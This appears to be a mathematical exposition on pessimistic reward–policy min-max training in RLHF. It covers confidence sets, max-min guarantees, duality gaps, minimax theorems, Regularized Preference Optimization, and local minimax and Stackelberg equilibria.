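# What reward–policy training converges to: saddle points, local minimax and Stackelberg solutions, and their distance from the max-min policy

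## The reward–policy game and the guarantee that max-min policies carry

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to adjust a language model to what people want. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the *policy*, a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

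The reward model is estimated from a finite number of comparisons, and a policy trained hard against it tends to find responses that score well but that people dislike. This is called reward over-optimization. Several methods try to limit it by training the policy against an adversary, which picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst among those that still fit the comparisons. This sets up a zero-sum game, the *reward–policy game*, in which the policy maximizes and the reward model minimizes. The theorems about such methods concern the policy with the best worst-case value. In practice, people train two neural networks with alternating gradient steps, and it isn't obvious that this training ends at that policy, or even near it.

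### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual model of the comparisons goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each response $y$ has a reward $r(y)$ (the notation omits the prompt), and the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. The reward model is fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction, a pretrained language model with an added layer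 that maps its last internal representation to a single number. The policy then maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this failure to distribution shift. As the policy trains, its responses move away from the ones that people compared, and the fitted reward for these new responses is mostly guesswork. The paper's toy example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data compare only a with b. A reward model that scores the three at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 fits these data exactly as well as the true rewards do, because a leads b by 0.5 in both. A policy that maximizes this score always answers c, the worst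 of the three.

The KL penalty is only a crude way to limit exploitation of the reward model. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that the penalty depends on how far the responses have moved from the reference policy, regardless of how uncertain the reward model is about them. A weak penalty therefore allows exploitation, and a strong one also restricts the policy where the data are good.

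More data of the same kind may not help either. For rewards that are linear in known features, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a case with four actions in which the policy that is greedy for the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons are used. In the same case, the loss of a pessimistic policy falls like one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

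### The confidence set and the pessimistic value

Zhu and colleagues apply pessimism by drawing an ellipsoid of plausible parameters around the fitted ones, valuing each policy by the worst parameters inside it, and returning the policy whose worst case is best. With linear rewards, a policy's worst-case value equals its fitted value minus a penalty that is larger in directions the data cover thinly.

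A few months later Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the linearity. Their rewards score whole trajectories, sequences of states and actions; for a language model, a complete response plays that part. Let $L(r)$ be the negative log-likelihood of all $N$ comparisons under the reward function $r$, so that lower means a better fit, and let $\hat r$ be the best-fitting reward. The *confidence set* holds every reward function in the chosen class that fits nearly as well:

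$$\mathcal R=\{\,r:\ L(r)\le L(\hat r)+\zeta\,\}.$$

The slack $\zeta$ grows with the logarithm of the complexity of the reward class. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with this slack, the set contains the true reward $r^\star$ with high probability if people's choices follow the preference model and the reward class contains $r^\star$.

Write $J(\pi;r)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$, and fix a reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The *pessimistic value* of $\pi$ is its lowest value relative to the reference under any reward in the set, and the *max-min policy* is the policy for which this is highest:

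$$P(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r)\big],\qquad \pi_{\rm mm}\in\arg\max_\pi P(\pi).$$

In the toy example, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the comparisons pin a's lead over b to between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the reference answers a or b with equal probability. The pessimistic values of always giving one response are then easy to work out:

| Response | True reward | A reward that fits the data | Pessimistic value |
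|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| c | 0 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

The worst reward in the set for c gives c 0, a 1 and b 0.6. No mixture of the three answers has a worst-case reward above 0.2, so the max-min policy always answers a.

We subtract a reference because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no preference probability, so no amount of data can determine the overall level. Without the subtraction, the worst case for a in the toy example shifts the whole scale down until b has a reward of 0 and a has 0.4, which is 0.6 below a's true reward even though the data cover a well. With the subtraction, the worst case is 0.2, compared with a true relative value of 0.25. Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference feature vector for the same reason, and show a two-action case where the uncertainty about an action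 can grow without limit if nothing is subtracted.

The choice of reference varies. Zhan and colleagues recommend one of the distributions that produced the compared responses, while Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues allow any acceptable answers and give a different motive, to keep the method from becoming too pessimistic. Since $P$ depends on the reference, pessimistic values from two runs are comparable only if both runs use the same reference.

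Nobody has a practical way to hold a neural network exactly inside $\mathcal R$, so implementations usually replace the hard constraint with a data-fit loss:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\ \big[J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r)+\beta L(r)\big].$$

The reward model may now leave the set, at a price. A small $\beta$ makes the price low and the method more pessimistic. If the problem is convex in the reward, then for any single policy some $\beta$ reproduces the hard constraint, but the right $\beta$ differs from policy to policy. A run with one fixed $\beta$ therefore plays a closely related game and not quite the original one. Zhan and colleagues offered this form as a practical substitute, and Liu and colleagues note that it came without a bound on the number of comparisons it needs. They prove such a bound for their own version, which adds a KL term to the policy's payoff and puts the weight, $\eta$, on the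 value part instead of on the loss. (They also show when min and max may change places, which turns the game into a simpler training loss, Regularized Preference Optimization.)

### Deriving the guarantee

Suppose that $r^\star$ lies in $\mathcal R$ and that training returns a policy $\hat\pi$ whose pessimistic value is within $e$ of the highest one. Take any other policy $\pi$ as a comparator, for instance the best policy that the data cover. Define the width of the confidence set at $\pi$ as the largest amount by which some reward in the set undervalues $\pi$:

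$$W(\pi)=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\big[J(\pi;r^\star)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r^\star)\big]-\big[J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r)\big]\Big\}.$$

Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\hat\pi;r^\star)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r^\star)&\ \ge\ P(\hat\pi) &&\text{(the true reward is in the set)}\\
&\ \ge\ P(\pi)-e &&\text{(}\hat\pi\text{ is within } e \text{ of the best)}\\
&\ =\ J(\pi;r^\star)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r^\star)-W(\pi)-e &&\text{(definition of } W\text{)}.
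\end{aligned}
$$

The reference terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(\hat\pi;r^\star)\ \ge\ J(\pi;r^\star)-W(\pi)-e.$$

This holds for every comparator at once. The width appears only at the comparator, not at $\hat\pi$, because pessimism already lowers $P(\hat\pi)$ when $\hat\pi$ puts probability on responses that nobody compared. If the comparator is the reference, the width is zero, so the true value of $\hat\pi$ is at most $e$ below that of the reference. Zhan and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing a reference from the data, since an exact max-min policy then never does worse than the policy that generated the data.

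### What the data have to cover

The width $W(\pi)$ is small when the data *cover* the comparator, meaning that a reward function which agrees with the truth on the compared pairs can't be far off on the responses that $\pi$ gives. Zhan and colleagues express this with a coefficient $C(\pi)$. For each candidate reward they divide its error in valuing $\pi$ against the reference by its root-mean-square error on pairs drawn like the data, and they take the largest such ratio. Their main theorem then amounts to

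$$W(\pi)\ \lesssim\ C(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures the complexity of the reward class, $\delta$ is the probability that the statement fails, and $\kappa$ reflects how flat the preference curve becomes at large reward gaps. Halving the width takes four times as many comparisons.

The data need to cover only the comparator, which is a much weaker requirement than covering everything a model could write, but still a restriction. If c in the toy example were truly as good as a, with the same data, the pessimistic value of c would still be −0.8, and the width at c would be 1.05 on a scale where no two rewards differ by more than 1. The guarantee would then place no useful limit on how far the max-min policy could fall short of a policy that answers c.

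Long responses make coverage harder. Zhan and colleagues show that there are problems in which any single step is at most twice as likely under the comparator as in the data, yet some whole sequence of $H$ steps is $2^{H}$ times as likely, which is more than a million times for 20 steps. They also prove that step-by-step coverage is not enough for any algorithm when people compare whole trajectories. The problem is less severe when the reward class is structured, and for linear rewards $C(\pi)$ can be far smaller than one would expect from the probability ratios.

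The factor $\kappa$ is large too, about 150 with the curve $\sigma$ and rewards between 0 and 5, and the theorem leaves a universal constant unspecified. The bound is therefore best read as a rate, since it gives no number for $W(\pi)$ to compare with a measured $e$.

### The term that the theorems set to zero

Zhan and colleagues prove their theorem for an exact maximizer of $P$, and Liu and colleagues do the same for their penalized objective. In both cases $e=0$ by assumption. For a policy that comes out of real training, $e$ is the *shortfall*,

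$$e=P(\pi_{\rm mm})-P(\hat\pi),$$

and it is a global quantity. It compares $\hat\pi$ with the best policy in the whole class, so a run whose gradients have vanished, and which no small change to the policy could improve, may still have a large $e$. Nor does anything in the derivation make $e$ shrink as comparisons accumulate. Past some point a larger dataset narrows only the part of the bound that has stopped mattering.

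Suppose that training in the toy example stalls at the reference policy, which answers a or b with equal probability. Its pessimistic value is 0 and the best possible is 0.2, so $e=0.2$. The width at a is 0.05, so the guarantee gives a true value of at least $1-0.05-0.2=0.75$. The stalled policy's true value is exactly 0.75, so the bound is tight here. The loss from optimization is four times the loss from limited data.

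The same three steps, applied to the penalized objective of Liu and colleagues, show that an error of $e'$ in the objective can reduce true reward by up to $e'/\eta$. At $\eta=0.01$, for example, the loss in true reward may be as large as 0.2 even when the objective looks converged to within 0.002. Their theorem sets $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so the same error in the objective allows a larger loss in reward as the dataset grows.

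The max-min problem is hard to solve exactly. Zhan and colleagues call the max-min step "computationally hard in general", and Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network. Computing $P$ for one policy requires training a reward model against that policy to the minimum of a non-convex problem, and the policy changes at every step. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the construction as a two-level problem in which the parameters of the reward model and the policy depend on each other.

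The practical method is gradient descent–ascent. In Zhan and colleagues' version, each round samples a response from the current policy, a response from the reference and one recorded comparison. The policy takes a step that makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward model takes a step that lowers the score of the policy's response, raises the score of the reference response, and keeps the recorded comparison probable. Both gradient estimates are unbiased and take little compute to calculate. The appendix presents them as enough to run the procedure, but includes no theorem about where it stops.

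Gupta and colleagues train this way on document summarization and a helpful-assistant task, with a preference or reward model as the policy's opponent. A prompted Gemini model judged the responses. Their quality did not drop with further training, while standard methods either over-optimized or made limited progress. This is decent evidence that alternating steps can return useful policies, but weak evidence about $e$, because a judge's win rate does not measure the distance to the highest pessimistic value, and the game they train on approximates the objective in their theory.

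Anyone who relies on the max-min guarantee for such a run therefore needs to find out which policy the alternating steps return and how large $e$ is for that policy.

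## Checking whether the order of min and max matters

The max-min guarantee assumes that the policy is chosen first and the reward is then set to the worst case for that policy. Alternating gradient steps don't clearly put either one first. Some methods deliberately choose the reward first, because the best policy for a fixed reward is often easier to compute than the worst reward for a fixed policy. Neither practice does any harm if both orders lead to the same policy, so it makes sense to check whether the order matters before looking at a particular training run.

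### Moving second never hurts

Write $f(\pi,r)$ for the payoff. For any policy $\pi'$ and any reward $r'$,

$$\min_r f(\pi',r)\ \le\ f(\pi',r')\ \le\ \max_\pi f(\pi,r').$$

The left side doesn't involve $r'$, and the right side doesn't involve $\pi'$. Choosing the $\pi'$ that makes the left side largest and the $r'$ that makes the right side smallest gives

$$\max_\pi\min_r f(\pi,r)\ \le\ \min_r\max_\pi f(\pi,r).$$

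This inequality is called *weak duality*. It holds for any payoff and any two sets, with suprema and infima replacing any maxima and minima that don't exist. The *duality gap* is the right side minus the left side.

A positive gap rules out a *saddle point* (also called a Nash equilibrium), which is a pair from which neither player gains by changing alone. If $(\pi^*,r^*)$ were such a pair, then

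$$\min_r\max_\pi f\ \le\ \max_\pi f(\pi,r^*)\ =\ f(\pi^*,r^*)\ =\ \min_r f(\pi^*,r)\ \le\ \max_\pi\min_r f,$$

and weak duality would force the two values to be equal. So when the gap is positive, training can at best find a pair that resists small changes, and sometimes not even that. A simple example comes from Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan's *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2020). With the payoff $\sin(x+y)$, whoever moves second can bring $x+y$ to any angle. The value is therefore −1 if the minimizer moves second and 1 if the maximizer does, and no saddle point exists, not even a local one. Each order still has a solution of its own. Jin and colleagues note that this is always so when the payoff is continuous and both sets are compact (closed and bounded, in finite dimensions).

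### A game with three responses

Suppose a policy can give responses A, B and S, and two reward functions fit the comparisons well enough to stay in the confidence set. Their scores for A differ sharply, as do their scores for B, but both score S as mildly good.

| | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under $r_1$ | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Reward under $r_2$ | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |

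If the reference gives A and B equally often, its expected reward is 0 under both functions, so subtracting it changes nothing. A policy that gives A, B and S with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $s$ has the pessimistic value $0.2s-|a-b|$. This is highest when the policy always answers S, so the max-min value is 0.2.

Now let the reward commit first. Against $r_1$ the policy answers A and gets 1, and against $r_2$ it answers B and gets 1. The min-max value is therefore 1, and the duality gap is 0.8. The policy that comes out of this order is much worse than the value suggests. The best reply to $r_1$ is A, whose pessimistic value is −1, so the shortfall from the max-min policy is 1.2. (Replying in turn doesn't help, since the worst reward for A is $r_2$, the best reply to $r_2$ is B, and the worst reward for B is $r_1$ again.)

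The gap closes if the reward player may also choose a weighted average $q\,r_1+(1-q)\,r_2$. The three responses then have rewards of $2q-1$, $1-2q$ and 0.2, so the best reply has a reward equal to the larger of $|2q-1|$ and 0.2. This is lowest, at 0.2, for any $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6, so min-max now equals max-min.

Adding averages of $r_1$ and $r_2$ doesn't change any policy's pessimistic value, because a fixed policy's expected reward changes linearly between $r_1$ and $r_2$ and so reaches its minimum at one of them. The averages help the reward player only when it has to commit first.

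### The conditions for equality

Von Neumann's original minimax theorem covers the case where both players choose probabilities over finitely many options and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. The game with averages is of this kind. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a much more general version. Translated to the reward–policy game, the two values are equal if

- the set of policies and the set of rewards are convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members, and at least one of them is compact;
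- for each fixed reward, the payoff is quasi-concave in the policy, so that the policies scoring at least $c$ form a convex set for every $c$;
- for each fixed policy, the payoff is quasi-convex in the reward, so that the rewards scoring at most $c$ form a convex set;
- the payoff is upper semicontinuous in the policy and lower semicontinuous in the reward, which any continuous payoff satisfies.

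The continuity condition cannot be dropped. Sion gives a payoff on the unit square that satisfies every other condition but has a max-min value of 0 and a min-max value of 1. Expected reward is continuous in both arguments when rewards are bounded, so the reward–policy game meets the continuity condition.

Another version, which Sion credits to Kneser and Fan, doesn't need convex sets. It needs the payoff to be *convex-like* in the reward: for any two rewards $r_1,r_2$ in the set and any weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the set contains some $r_3$ with

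$$f(\pi,r_3)\ \le\ \alpha f(\pi,r_1)+(1-\alpha)f(\pi,r_2)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

The same $r_3$ has to work against all policies. *Concave-like* is the mirror condition for the policy. If both conditions hold, the order of min and max doesn't matter as long as the reward set is compact and the payoff is lower semicontinuous in the reward. If the reward set is convex and the payoff is convex in the reward, $r_3$ can be the average, but it doesn't have to be.

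### The policy side

The expected reward $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$ is linear in the probabilities $\pi(y)$, so this payoff is concave in the policy. Subtracting a KL penalty keeps it concave. The set of all policies is convex because any weighted average of two policies is also a policy, which can be run by tossing a weighted coin to choose which of the two answers.

A language model of fixed size is more restricted, because the average of two models' output distributions need not be the output of any single model of that size. This can also create a gap between max-min and min-max. Suppose S is removed from the game, averages of $r_1$ and $r_2$ are allowed, and the policy can choose only between "always A" and "always B". Max-min is then −1 and min-max is 0. If the policy may toss a coin, both are 0. This is probably the smaller worry for a large model, which can put nearly any distribution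 on the likely responses to a single prompt. But that is a judgement about capacity, and the theorems assume an unrestricted class.

### The reward side

The requirement to fit the data causes no difficulty. The Bradley–Terry loss $L$ is convex in the reward values, so if two rewards both fit within the slack $\zeta$, their average does as well. The confidence set is therefore convex whenever the reward class is. Whether the class is convex depends on how someone builds the reward model:

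| Reward class | Does it contain the average of any two members? |
|---|---|
| Linear scores on fixed features, weights in a bounded ball | Yes |
| All functions within given bounds on their size and slope | Yes |
| A short list of trained reward models | No |
| A neural network with all layers trainable | Generally not |

A reward model that trains only its last linear layer, on top of a frozen language model, belongs in the first row. If the lower layers also train, the average of two reward models is an ensemble that usually no single network of the same size can compute, so the reward models don't form a convex set. Bounding the weights puts them all inside the convex class in the second row, but they make up only part of that class and still don't form a convex set.

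### Nonconvex parameters and nonconvex classes

The max-min and min-max values of a game between neural networks depend only on which policies and rewards the networks can represent, not on how the weights describe them. Such games are often called "nonconvex" because the payoff is nonconvex in the weights, but this is the wrong test for whether the order of min and max matters.

For example, let a single parameter $\varphi$ set the mixture weight in the three-response game to $q=(1+\sin\varphi)/2$. The rewards of A and B are then $\sin\varphi$ and $-\sin\varphi$, neither of which is convex in $\varphi$. But varying $\varphi$ still produces every weighted average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, so the gap is zero.

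By comparison, the payoff $\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$ is linear in each of the points $(\sin x,\cos x)$ and $(\cos y,\sin y)$. There is still a gap of 2 because each player can reach only the points on a circle. If both could also choose points inside the circle, they would both choose the centre, and the gap would fall to 0.

*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) assumes that the payoff between the models is concave-convex and that the nonconvexity comes from the neural parametrization. The reward–policy game satisfies this assumption, since expected reward is linear in the policy and in the reward, and the data-fit loss is convex. But as the circle shows, max-min and min-max can still give different values unless the reachable models also form a convex set, or something close to one.

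When they do, the game has *hidden convexity*. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) studies games of this type and defines *von Neumann solutions* as parameters that implement the saddle point of the hidden game. These solutions are a subset of the local Nash equilibria. The paper proves that, for its class of games, gradient descent–ascent stabilizes around them or converges to them.

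With hidden convexity, the order of min and max doesn't matter, but training can still fail. In the one-parameter example, suppose the policy answers A and $\varphi=\pi/2$, where the reward is $r_1$. The reward player would do much better at $r_2$, but the derivative of $\sin\varphi$ is zero at this point, so a gradient step leaves $\varphi$ unchanged. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) treat the general form of this problem in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*. The convergence guarantees require the networks' outputs to keep responding to their weights in every direction, and they fail when the Jacobian (the matrix of these responses) becomes nearly singular. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that wide enough two-layer networks, started from suitable random weights, avoid this with high probability. Alternating descent–ascent then gets as close to a Nash equilibrium as desired.

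That result is encouraging, but it doesn't directly apply to RLHF. It requires each player's own loss to be strongly convex in the network's outputs, and the Bradley–Terry loss isn't, because adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. The required width also grows like n³/d, where n is the number of training samples and d is the input dimension. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 input dimensions, that is a billion hidden units, ignoring constants and the other factors in the bound.

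### Ties between best replies

The two orders aren't interchangeable even when the duality gap is zero. In the three-response game with averages, the reward player can commit to $0.4\,r_1+0.6\,r_2$, which gives A, B and S rewards of −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. This is a min-max reward, since no response earns more than 0.2. But B and S tie as best responses, and a policy that answers B has a pessimistic value of −1, a shortfall of 1.2 from the max-min value.

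To see what equality does give, let $\hat r$ be a min-max reward and $\pi_{\rm mm}$ a max-min policy. If the gap is zero, then

$$\max_\pi f(\pi,\hat r)\ =\ \min_r f(\pi_{\rm mm},r)\ \le\ f(\pi_{\rm mm},\hat r)\ \le\ \max_\pi f(\pi,\hat r),$$

so all of these are equal and $\pi_{\rm mm}$ is a best reply to $\hat r$. Nothing here says that every best reply to $\hat r$ is a max-min policy. That follows only if there is just one best reply.

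A KL penalty supplies the uniqueness. Let $\pi_0$ be the model that training starts from and $\tau$ the weight of the penalty. For any reward $r$, exactly one policy maximizes expected reward minus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$:

$$\pi_r(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\tau)}{Z_r},\qquad Z_r=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\tau).$$

In the three-response game with $\pi_0$ uniform and $\tau=0.1$, the only min-max reward is now the even mixture of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The reply to this mixture is a policy that gives S about 79% of the time and A and B about 11% each. Its worst-case expected reward is 0.157, a little below 0.2, because the penalty has slightly changed the game.

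A smaller $\tau$ reduces that loss but brings back a near-tie. At $\tau=0.01$, the reply to the even mixture almost always answers S. The reward $0.4\,r_1+0.6\,r_2$ is no longer optimal, but its value differs from the min-max value by only 0.007, and the reply to it answers B half the time. That policy's worst case is −0.4, a shortfall of 0.6. Uniqueness therefore protects a method that finds the min-max reward exactly, but when the penalty is weak, a nearly optimal reward can still lead to a bad policy.

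### Regularized Preference Optimization

Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), the method of Liu and colleagues, is the clearest case of someone stating the exchange of min and max as a theorem and then building a training loss on it. Let $\bar L(r)=L(r)/N$ be the average loss per comparison. Their payoff is

$$\phi(\pi,r)=\eta\big[J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\big]+\bar L(r),$$

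and the statistical guarantee holds for the policy that maximizes $\min_r\phi(\pi,r)$. The exchange rests on their Assumption 5.5, which says that the reward class is compact and that $\phi$ is convex-like on it. Fan's version of the minimax theorem then gives equality. Theorem 5.6 adds the argument about unique replies: if $\hat r$ solves the reward-first problem, its KL-regularized best reply $\pi_{\hat r}$ also solves the policy-first problem. The guarantee carries over, for an exact $\hat r$.

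The reason for going to this trouble is that the reward-first problem has an inner maximum in closed form. Inserting $\pi_r$ leaves a minimization over the reward alone:

$$\min_r\ \eta\big[-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r)+\tau\log Z_r\big]+\bar L(r).$$

Solving the formula for $\pi_r$ the other way round gives $r(y)=\tau\log\big(\pi_r(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)+\tau\log Z_r$. The loss $\bar L$ depends only on differences between rewards, so $\log Z_r$ drops out of it. In the other term it cancels against the $\tau\log Z_r$ already there. Apart from a constant, what remains is a loss for the language model $\pi_\theta$ itself:

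$$\min_\theta\ \underbrace{\eta\tau\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{imitation}}\ +\ \underbrace{\bar L\big(\tau\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)\big)}_{\text{preference}}.$$

The preference term is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The imitation term trains the policy to copy the reference responses, which here are the preferred responses in the dataset. Training no longer involves an adversary. In the toy example from Liu and colleagues, with one comparison of a over b, any policy that never answers b minimizes the preference loss, including one that answers c half the time. Adding the imitation term leaves only the policy that always answers a.

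With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO won 56% and 54% of comparisons against DPO for two 7-billion-parameter models, on 150 test prompts each. Both results are within about one and a half standard errors of an even split. Results on the AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench benchmarks also slightly favor RPO. These experiments test whether the imitation term is useful, which it could be even if the min and max could not be exchanged.

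### The assumption that a neural reward class leaves open

Compactness is easy to arrange by keeping the weights in a closed, bounded set, but the convex-like condition is harder to satisfy. Liu and colleagues show that it holds for convex classes and mention linear and Lipschitz ones, but they don't verify it for the networks they train.

For their payoff, the condition can be worked out explicitly. Let $d=r_3-\alpha r_1-(1-\alpha)r_2$ be the amount by which the candidate $r_3$ overrates each response, compared with the average. The KL terms on the two sides cancel, and the policy that comes closest to violating the inequality puts all its probability on the most overrated response. So $r_3$ passes exactly when

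$$\eta\Big(\max_y d(y)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}[d(y)]\Big)\ \le\ \alpha\bar L(r_1)+(1-\alpha)\bar L(r_2)-\bar L(r_3),$$

with the left side averaged over prompts. A network can therefore pass without reproducing the average. It may underrate responses that appear in neither the reference nor the comparisons, and it may overrate some responses if it fits the comparisons better than $r_1$ and $r_2$ do on average. At $\eta=0.005$, the value used in the main experiments, overrating a response by 1 costs only 0.005 in average loss.

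This is less generous than it sounds when $r_1$ and $r_2$ already fit about as well as anything in the class, because $r_3$ then has almost no room to fit better. Once that room is small compared with $\eta$, $r_3$ can't overrate any response by much, relative to its average error on the reference responses. A pessimistic method has to deal with exactly this case, where rewards fit equally well but disagree about responses nobody compared.

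In RPO the reward class is also implicit, consisting of the functions $\tau\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ for all settings of the language model's weights. A weighted average of two of these corresponds to a policy proportional to $\pi_1^{\alpha}\pi_2^{1-\alpha}$ over whole responses. A language model normalizes its probabilities one token at a time, and a single model of the same size may not be able to represent that product.

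The duality gap is small if the class comes close to containing every mixture of its rewards. Suppose that for every mixture, some single network has a payoff at most $\varepsilon$ above the mixture's, whatever the policy. The minimax theorem holds for mixtures, and allowing them doesn't change the max-min value, so the duality gap is at most $\varepsilon$. In the three-response game without averages, $r_1$ exceeds the mixture $0.6\,r_1+0.4\,r_2$ by at most 0.8, which equals the gap.

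*EXOTIC* (2025), a paper on exact min-max algorithms, proves an equality without requiring convexity on one of the two sides. With the sides swapped to fit the reward–policy game, the reward player can commit to a list of $d+1$ rewards, where $d$ is the dimension of the policy space, and the payoff is adapted to that list. With three responses, $d$ is 2, so three rewards are enough, but for a language model $d$ is far too large for the result to give a usable number.

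The inequality for $r_3$ suggests a test for a particular run. Given two trained reward models that both fit the comparisons but rank new responses differently, one can train a single network of the same architecture to match their average, then look for the responses it overrates most relative to that average. If a large error remains after further training, the order may matter. A small error is only weak evidence that the order doesn't matter, because the condition applies to all pairs in the class, and a search over sampled responses can miss the one that a policy would find.

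## Classifying the point at which training stopped

If the order of min and max may matter, the pair of networks where a run converges may solve the policy-first problem, the reward-first problem, both or neither. Only a solution to the policy-first problem has the max-min guarantee, so convergence alone doesn't establish it. The optimization literature defines all of these cases and provides tests that use the second derivatives of the payoff to distinguish many of them.

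### Global solutions

Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights, $w$ the reward model's weights and $f(\theta,w)$ the payoff. A pair $(\theta^*,w^*)$ is a *global saddle point*, the kind defined earlier, if, for all $\theta$ and $w$,

$$f(\theta,w^*)\ \le\ f(\theta^*,w^*)\ \le\ f(\theta^*,w).$$

A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the solution of a game in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's best reply. Each order has its own:

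- In the policy-first order, $\theta^*$ maximizes $m(\theta)=\min_w f(\theta,w)$, and $w^*$ is a worst reward for $\theta^*$. This $\theta^*$ is the max-min policy.
- In the reward-first order, $w^*$ minimizes $M(w)=\max_\theta f(\theta,w)$, and $\theta^*$ is a best reply to $w^*$.

Most papers on the subject let the minimizer move first, including the one by Jin and colleagues, who call the solution a *global minimax point*. The minimizer in the reward–policy game is the reward model, so their results describe the game in which the reward model moves first. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2022) obtains the version in which the policy moves first, the *global maximin point*, by swapping the players and changing the sign of the payoff.

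A pair is a global saddle point exactly when it solves both orders. The two orders can also have separate solutions, as with $\sin(x+y)$. In another example, from Zhang, Poupart and Yu, with $x$ for the reward and $y$ for the policy, the payoff is

$$\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac12x^2+xy.$$

If the reward commits first, it must choose $x=0$, because the policy can raise the payoff without limit against any other $x$. The value is then 0. If the policy commits first, its best choice is $y=0$, the worst replies are $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and the value is −1/4. The payoff is linear in the policy, so the gap between the two values comes entirely from how the payoff depends on the reward.

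### Local solutions and the radius function

Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, and gradient training responds only to the payoff near the current weights. The simplest local notion is the *local saddle point*, a pair that satisfies the saddle inequalities for all $\theta$ and $w$ within some small distance. Each inequality varies one player's choice while holding the other's fixed, so the definition doesn't account for who moves first.

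Jin and colleagues define a local solution that does. A pair is a *local minimax point* if there are a $\delta_0>0$ and a function $h$, with $h(\delta)\to0$ as $\delta\to0$, such that for every $\delta\le\delta_0$ and all $\theta$ and $w$ within $\delta$ of $\theta^*$ and $w^*$,

$$f(\theta,w^*)\ \le\ f(\theta^*,w^*)\ \le\ \max_{\|\theta'-\theta^*\|\le h(\delta)} f(\theta',w).$$

On the left, the policy is a local best reply. On the right, if the reward model moves by up to $\delta$ and the policy replies by moving up to $h(\delta)$, the payoff is no lower than before, so the reward model gains nothing from the move.

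The function $h$ limits how far the policy may move in reply. With $h=0$ the policy cannot reply, and the definition becomes that of a local saddle point. Since $h$ has to shrink to zero, only payoffs arbitrarily close to the point matter, but the policy may still move much further than the reward model, for example by $\sqrt\delta$. If the reply radius stayed fixed, payoffs far away could decide whether the point qualifies. An older definition by Evtushenko has this flaw. Jin and colleagues give a point that satisfies that definition in a large region but not in a smaller region inside it.

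The right-hand condition is equivalent to requiring that, for every small enough $\epsilon$, $w^*$ is a local minimum of the best payoff the policy can reach within $\epsilon$ of $\theta^*$. The neighbourhood in which $w^*$ is the minimum may shrink with $\epsilon$. Zhang, Poupart and Yu prove that if the payoff is continuous and the same neighbourhood works for a sequence of radii shrinking to zero, the point is a local saddle.

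A *local maximin point* reverses the roles in a local minimax point. The reward model is a local best reply to the policy, and no small change to the policy raises its payoff once the reward model has adjusted locally in response. This is the local counterpart of the max-min policy.

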